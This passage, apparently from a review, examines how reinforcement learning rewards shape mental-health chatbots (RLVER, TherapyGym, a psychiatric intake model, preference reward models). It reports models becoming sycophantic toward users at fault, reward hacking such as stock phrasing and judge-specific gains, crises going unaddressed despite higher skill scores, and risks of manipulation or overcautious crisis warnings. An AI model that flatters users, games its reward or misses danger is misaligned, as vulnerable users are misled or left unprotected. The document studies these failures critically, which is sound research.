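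Even a perfectly consistent mood score would measure satisfaction, which can move in the opposite direction from welfare. Suppose reassuring the man with OCD about his stove left his mood at 80, while helping him tolerate the doubt left it at 40. RLVER would reward the reassurance twice as much, even though reassurance strengthens the ritual. The same problem would arise in exposure therapy.

The hidden intentions reduce this problem for some users. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user wanted help reflecting on their own part in events, and in another 66 the user wanted a critical analysis of the problem. Simply agreeing with these users should not improve their mood. But in 66 other scenarios the user believed they were not at fault and wanted the model to say so, and in 57 the user wanted sincere praise for what they had done. The reward for pleasing these users did not depend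 on whether they were right.

### Testing for sycophancy

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what a model learns from such a mixture. They count 24.6% of RLVER's users as seeking validation, which matches the 66 who wanted to hear they were not at fault plus the 57 who wanted praise. The model isn't told which users these are. It might learn to identify them and agree only with them, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did with gameable users, or it might become more likely to agree with everyone.

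The researchers retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in RLVER's environment, using a different language model to play the users. They changed the share of validation-seekers to 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50% and kept the other settings the same. They then gave the trained models 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. In half of them, Reddit readers had judged the writer to be at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it said the writer was not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

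Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the writers who were at fault. After training without validation-seekers, the rate was 34% to 36%. When training included them, the rate rose by about 3 or 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in their share, depending on which of two judge models labelled the replies. Two people also labelled 150 replies, and where they agreed with each other, the judges matched them at least 96% of the time.

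To find out whether the models had become worse at recognising fault, the researchers used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to distinguish two groups from the readiness to say yes:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of writers not at fault whom the model endorsed, and F is the same share for writers who were at fault. The function z converts each share to a position on a normal curve. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes the two groups better, and a lower c means it endorses more readily. The second row of the table shows the original model's figures after applying the average changes that one judge found for a 50% share of validation-seekers.

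| Model | Endorsed when not at fault | Endorsed when at fault | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61% | 34% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Trained with 50% validation-seekers (calculated) | 79% | 50% | 0.81 | −0.39 |

The model distinguished the two groups at least as well as before, but it endorsed both more often, so teaching it to recognise fault would not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest changing the mix of simulated users or adding some who reward the model for challenging them. They also tried penalising endorsements in the reward, but they do not recommend this because the results varied too much between training runs.

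Asking for honesty helped only slightly. Among writers who were at fault, endorsements rose by 11 percentage points when they asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 when they did not. During training, a user's first message gave the model little information about what the user wanted. When the researchers stated the user's goal during training, the model mostly singled out users seeking validation. It endorsed at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other users who were at fault less often than the original model did.

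The effect persisted when the researchers replaced the mood score with another model's rating of the whole conversation, made without access to the user's hidden goal. When people at fault asked for honesty, models trained with 50% validation-seekers still endorsed them about 13 percentage points more often than models trained with none, compared with 17 points under the mood score. The rating model had access to users' reactions, so their preferences may have influenced its ratings indirectly. Replacing the mood score with a general quality rating might therefore leave much of the problem in place.

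Standard tests largely did not detect the change. On a common sycophancy test, the Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original model. Scores on an emotional intelligence test also didn't track the share of validation-seekers.

The researchers also tested empathetic models that other teams had released. When people who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the six usable models endorsed them more often than their starting models did, according to both judges. These five included three versions of RLVER, though the increase was only 3 to 6 points for the version trained with GRPO and no written reasoning. Kardia-R1's rate was 64%, up from 30% for its starting model, according to one judge. The released models differ from their starting models in several ways, so the comparison can't show that the mix of users caused the increases. It does suggest that the problem also occurs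 outside the retraining experiment.

The controlled experiment is good evidence that the mix of simulated users can make a small model more sycophantic, but the size of the effect is less certain. Endorsement of people who were at fault and asked for honesty rose by 11 points in one training run and 21 in another, although both runs used the same 50% share and the same judge. The test also used single replies about everyday conflicts and relied on Reddit readers' verdicts, which are only a rough standard of fault. Nobody in the study was delusional or planning to stop medication, so it can't show how these models would respond to someone who was.

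*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested RLVER's models with adversarial users. According to Zhang and colleagues, that audit covers attempts to manipulate the models into validating the user, but not whether they endorse people who are at fault.

### The missing test for dependence

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured emotional dependence. There is reason to look for it in RLVER, which prompts the model to bring the relationship closer, because Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking behaviour increased people's attachment. However, RLVER doesn't reward the model for keeping users talking, and a fully satisfied user ends the conversation by saying goodbye.

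A simulated user also never comes back the next day, cancels plans with a friend or tries to use the model less. To test for dependence, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use the original model or the RLVER version for several weeks. They could then measure how hard participants found it to stop and whether they saw less of other people.

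## Reinforcement learning from AI feedback

RLVER took its reward from a language model's estimate of how a simulated user felt. With AI feedback, a developer can instead have a model judge whether the reply was good, even if the user disliked it, and use that judgment as the reward. For the man with OCD who keeps asking about his stove, the developer could write instructions for the judge model to mark down reassurance, no matter how much it calms him.

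### From principles to a reward

The approach goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful replies, so they wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution. In the first stage of training, the model criticises its own replies against a principle and rewrites them, and supervised fine-tuning then trains it on the revised replies. In the second stage, the model writes pairs of replies and a judge model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a reward model, as people's choices do in training on human feedback.

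For example, an AI judge might compare a warm question about suicide with a bare hotline number as replies to a user who hasn't slept properly in weeks and can't see the point of anything. If the principle is "Prefer the reply that checks whether the person is safe and keeps talking to them", and the judge gives the question an 80% chance of being better, the usual formula for reward models puts the gap between the two scores at ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Under the principle "Prefer the reply that says least about self-harm", the same judge might choose the hotline number.

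Developers can change what they reward by rewriting a one-sentence principle, without collecting new labels. *Constitutional AI* lists this among its aims, along with getting rid of the evasive replies that earlier harmlessness training had encouraged. The drawback is that a short principle leaves the definition of good support to the judge model.

### How TherapyGym works

Clinical supervisors already have more detailed instructions in their rating scales. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) turned one such scale, the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, into a reward. Supervisors use it to score how well a therapist delivers CBT, rating each of 11 skills from 0 to 6.

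The Stanford team started with 106 patient profiles, each describing a person's history, beliefs and ways of coping, and used an automated method to expand them to 13,093. Training then repeated these steps:

1. Google's Gemma 3 4B plays a patient from one of the profiles, and the model in training, Qwen3-4B, plays the therapist. They write ten turns, five each.
2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as the judge (the team calls it TherapyJudge), reads the whole dialogue. It scores the therapist's skills and answers yes or no to four questions about safety.
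3. A formula combines these answers into one reward.
4. GRPO compares four dialogues with the same patient and makes the better ones more likely.

The reward counts nine of the skills: setting an agenda, asking for feedback, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration, pacing, focusing on key thoughts or behaviours, having a strategy for change, and setting homework. The researchers dropped the other two, guided discovery (helping clients reach their own conclusions) and the use of CBT techniques, because clinicians did not agree well enough when scoring them. The reward therefore leaves out two skills that are central to CBT.

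The four safety violations are giving medical advice, failing to address a crisis, failing to address abuse, and failing to address functional impairment (serious difficulty with work, self-care or other parts of daily life). None of them covers excessive caution.

The reward for a dialogue is the weighted skill scores minus the penalties:

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ − Σ λⱼvⱼ

Here sᵢ is the score for skill i divided by 6, wᵢ is its weight, vⱼ is 1 if the judge finds violation j and 0 if not, and λⱼ is the penalty for violation j.

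### What a missed crisis costs

Huang and colleagues set every skill weight to 1 and every penalty to 0.1. Under the formula as written, the nine skills can add up to 9, while committing all four violations subtracts only 0.4. One extra point on one skill adds 0.17, more than the 0.1 subtracted for missing a crisis.

The training program may have averaged the skill scores instead of adding them. The paper's training curves stay below 0.7, and the researchers say that penalties of 0.2 or more often made the reward negative early in training. At a penalty of 0.2, the untrained model would have earned about 1.1 if the scores were added and about −0.14 if they were averaged.

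A small penalty can fail under either version. Suppose a patient hints at suicide. In one dialogue, the therapist asks about it and spends the remaining turns on a safety plan. This leaves little room for an agenda or homework, and the therapist scores 3 on every skill. In the other, the therapist misses the hint, runs a polished CBT exercise and scores 4 on every skill.

| How the reward is calculated | Addresses the crisis | Misses the crisis |
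|---|---|---|
| Skills added, penalty 0.1 | 4.50 | 5.90 |
| Skills added, penalty 2 | 4.50 | 4.00 |
| Skills averaged, penalty 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Skills averaged, penalty 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

With the penalty the researchers used, training would favour the dialogue that misses the crisis. Reversing this would require a penalty above 1.5 if the skill scores are added together, or above 0.17 if they are averaged.

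The researchers tried penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. They chose 0.1 because larger penalties made training unstable, not because they had weighed therapeutic skill against missed crises. A penalty this small can still work when skill and safety don't conflict. If four dialogues with the same patient have almost equal skill scores, a difference of 0.1 is enough to determine which of them training reinforces.

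### Results before and after training

To check the results, two CBT-trained clinicians on the team rated 20 dialogues from the original model and 20 from the trained one without knowing which was which. The dialogues used 20 profiles that the researchers had kept out of training. In the February 2026 preprint, the average skill rating was 0.10 for the original model and 0.60 for the trained one, on a scale from 0 to 1. A later version revises these figures to 0.15 and 0.57, which the table uses. The table's safety rows give the share of dialogues with each violation.

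| | Clinicians, before | Clinicians, after | Judge, before | Judge, after | Judge, trained without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average skill | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Crisis not addressed | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Abuse not addressed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Impairment not addressed | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Medical advice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average violations | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

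The skill gain is large, and it appears in ratings by people who did not supply the reward. The safety gain is less certain. The fall from 0.5 to 0.2 means the therapist missed a crisis in about four of the 20 dialogues, down from about ten. If training had made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur roughly one time in ten. The average for violations also doesn't show the lack of progress on abuse, which the therapist still failed to address in about four dialogues.

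One of the paper's sample dialogues suggests how a skill score could rise while abuse goes unnoticed. A patient with fears about intimacy says letting their guard down feels like risking everything. The trained model answers that they are "catastrophizing", or assuming the worst without evidence. The researchers mark this as good CBT because it names a habit of thought. But the model had not asked whether anyone had hurt the patient, so it had no evidence that the fear was exaggerated. The dialogue doesn't show that there was abuse, but a therapist would want to know before calling the fear irrational.

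The last column is the best evidence that the penalty mattered. Without the penalty, training raised skill almost as much, but violations rose slightly from their starting level, and the judge found an unaddressed crisis in 70% of dialogues. This shows that a model can become much better at the visible techniques of CBT without getting any better at detecting danger. The penalty also did not lower skill scores, which were higher in the model trained with it. But the paper reports only one result for each setting, and another training run might have come out differently.

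Some of the skill gain may not have needed reinforcement learning. The original instructions asked only for a professional CBT therapist who was colloquial and concise, and did not mention agendas or homework. When the researchers left the model unchanged and used an automatic method to improve its instructions, the average score on the nine skills rose from 0.23 to 0.49, nearly three-quarters of the gain from reinforcement learning, which reached 0.59.

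### How good the judge was

TherapyJudge's skill scores had an average rank correlation of about 0.56 with the clinicians' scores. The two clinicians' scores correlated at 0.58 on the 23 dialogues both rated, so the judge agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Its correlation with the clinicians was much higher for collaboration (0.67) than for agenda-setting (0.30).

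The February preprint reported that the judge's safety labels were 99% accurate. The later version drops this claim and counts the judge's errors on 97 dialogues.

| Violation | Found by clinicians | Of these, found by the judge | Flagged by the judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis not addressed | 26 | 21 | 31 |
| Abuse not addressed | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Impairment not addressed | 43 | 38 | 32 |
| Medical advice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

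Clinicians found violations in 71 of the 388 labels (18%). The judge's accuracy on these labels was 80%, but a judge that never flagged anything would have scored 82%, so accuracy is not a useful measure here. The judge caught 61 of the 71 violations, as one would want from a screening tool. It also raised 68 false alarms, which made up more than half of everything it flagged.

The judge reported an unaddressed crisis in 31 of the 71 dialogues where clinicians saw none. Such false alarms cause a different problem in training than in screening, because a model can learn to avoid the penalty by bringing up suicide or crisis lines more often than a clinician would. No part of the reward discourages this, and the study did not measure whether the trained model had become overcautious.

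The test had only two real cases of abuse, far too few to show that the judge would reliably detect it. Medical advice never came up naturally, so the researchers inserted a sentence of it into 30 dialogues, and the judge flagged all 30.

### Checking TherapyGym for reward hacking

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which a model repeatedly revised its output for an evaluator, whose scores kept rising while the output's true quality fell. Huang and colleagues looked for signs of this in several ways.

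The researchers first rewrote therapist turns from 320 sessions to include more CBT jargon, raising the average number of jargon terms from 1.9 to 6.4. The judge's score fell slightly, from 0.232 to 0.228. Making the turns longer didn't raise the score either. This rules out two crude ways of inflating the score, but the researchers chose both in advance, whereas reinforcement learning finds whatever raises the score.

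They also had other models score the dialogues. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 both preferred the trained model by a wide margin, as did an outside clinician who rated 20 sessions without knowing which model had produced them. The gains also held with two patient simulators that were not used in training. The two skills left out of the reward improved as well, which would be surprising if the model had learned only to exploit the scoring of the other nine.

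The judge also scored 133 real counselling sessions led by clinicians, which other researchers had already labelled as high or low quality. It separated the two groups well, with averages across all 11 skills of 0.41 for the high-quality sessions and 0.13 for the low-quality ones. But the trained Qwen model averaged 0.61 on the same skills. A small language model is unlikely to be a much better therapist than the clinicians in the high-quality group, so the score probably partly measures how visibly a conversation follows the format of a CBT session, which good counselling doesn't have to do. In another experiment, fine-tuning the model to imitate human CBT therapists lowered its score on the nine skills from 0.23 to 0.15.

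No real patient talked to the trained model. All these checks concern what it writes in five short messages to a simulated one.

### A psychiatric interviewer trained by a judge

A larger study gives a better idea of how much a judge can overstate progress. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to conduct intake interviews, in which a psychiatrist takes a new patient's history and works out a diagnosis and a plan. The team, led by Google DeepMind, generated 48,243 patient scenarios for training. The more powerful Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each finished interview on a clinical rubric, with large penalties for safety failures.

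Thirty-two psychiatrists then played the patients in 60 scenarios. The trained model and the original each conducted one interview per scenario, and 15 other psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which model was which. The trained model scored higher in 46 of the 60 pairs. Its proposed diagnoses were appropriate 68% of the time, compared with 33% for the original. The gains therefore carried over from simulated patients to people acting as patients.

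The judge also preferred the trained model, choosing it in 55 of the 60 pairs. The judge and the psychiatrists both chose the trained model in 41 pairs and disagreed about the other 19. Their 68% agreement was slightly below the 72% expected by chance when both sides favour the same model so often, and Cohen's kappa was −0.14. The judge's choices correctly indicated that training had helped, but they did not predict which interviews the psychiatrists would think had improved.

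It also saw a bigger improvement than the psychiatrists did:

| Who rated the interviews | Who played the patients | Size of the gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | Psychiatrists | 0.71 |
| Judge | Psychiatrists | 1.48 |
| Judge | Language model | 2.11 |

Part of the difference between the first two rows is statistical, because only one psychiatrist scored each transcript, and noisier scores make a standardised gain look smaller. But the gain was also smaller with a judge from another company. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.165 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the judge and 0.270 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of what the model learned was probably specific to the judge used to train it.

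The researchers also wrote 256 scenarios to provoke unsafe behaviour, for example by having a patient hide a crisis behind a physical complaint. The trained model failed to send patients in acute danger to urgent care in 12.9% of scenarios, down from 30.5%. This is a substantial improvement, but the same family of models that supplied the reward also scored the responses, using an automated rubric. In the remaining failures, the model often didn't ask the question that would have revealed the danger. A filter on the model's output can't catch these cases because there is no harmful text to block.

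Training also made the interviews much longer. When psychiatrists played the patients, the original model typically sent 8 messages and the trained model 60. A rubric that rewards a complete history probably encourages this, but someone in distress may give up long before the interview ends. The psychiatrists did not report significantly higher overall satisfaction with the trained model. Schmidgall and colleagues also warn that a model rewarded for getting guarded patients to open up could learn to manipulate them.

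### Rewards learned from psychologists

Using clinicians' preferences as the reward does not prevent reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a counselling model trained with a reward model that predicts which reply a clinical psychologist would prefer. Most of the team work for Sword Health, a digital health company that owns the data, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly.

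The predicted preference rose throughout training, but the model's score on a separate test of mental health conversations peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. Most of the decline was in the quality of communication, while the score for clinical accuracy fell only slightly. By the end of training, about 60% of the model's replies began with "Okay", and it had picked up other habits, such as asking several questions at once. None of these habits is harmful in a single reply. A psychologist comparing two replies might even like them, and could not know that the model would use them with everyone.

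The researchers then added AI feedback to correct the problem. Every five training steps, a language model read 32 recent replies, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour and wrote a penalty for any new one. A second model checked every reply against the current list of penalties and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each match. With these penalties, the test score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80.

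The method catches only habits that a language model can recognise as bad. A tendency to overlook indirect hints of suicide might never appear on the list, because nothing in the replies would look odd. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that each term added to a reward gives the model something new to exploit. For example, a penalty for multi-part questions could lead a model to ask fewer questions altogether.

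### Judges and clinicians compared

The clearest advantage of AI feedback is its low cost. In the main TherapyGym run, an AI judge had to assess 17,920 dialogues, which Huang and colleagues estimate cost about $576, or three cents a dialogue. The whole run cost around $700. If a clinician took 15 minutes over each dialogue, the same work would take 4,480 hours, or more than two years full-time. Clinicians can instead rate a smaller set once and have a reward model generalise from it, as the psychologists did for Baldo and colleagues, but training may then exploit gaps in what they rated.

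A judge model can also be more consistent than human raters, since it applies the same instructions to every dialogue and doesn't get tired. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues agreed poorly even with a shared rubric. But consistency only helps when the judge is right. If three clinicians each approve 10% of bad replies and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will approve only 2.8%. If a judge model always approves the same 10%, asking it three times doesn't lower that rate, and reinforcement learning will push the model being trained towards those replies.

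A judge model probably shares more blind spots with the model it is training than clinicians share with each other, although clinicians' mistakes also overlap because they have similar training. In the study by Suhas and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was far more lenient than Claude Opus 4.6 towards replies that interrupted exposure therapy. A developer who used GPT-5.4 as the judge could train a model that is worse at exposure therapy without seeing any problem in the scores.

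Clinicians may therefore make the best use of their time by reading the dialogues that the judge scores highest late in training, where any errors the model has learned to exploit should be most common. Reading 200 of them would take about 50 hours at the same pace. They would need to choose dialogues in which the patient is in danger, since the others contain no crisis for the model to miss. Even if they found no missed crises in all 200, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.
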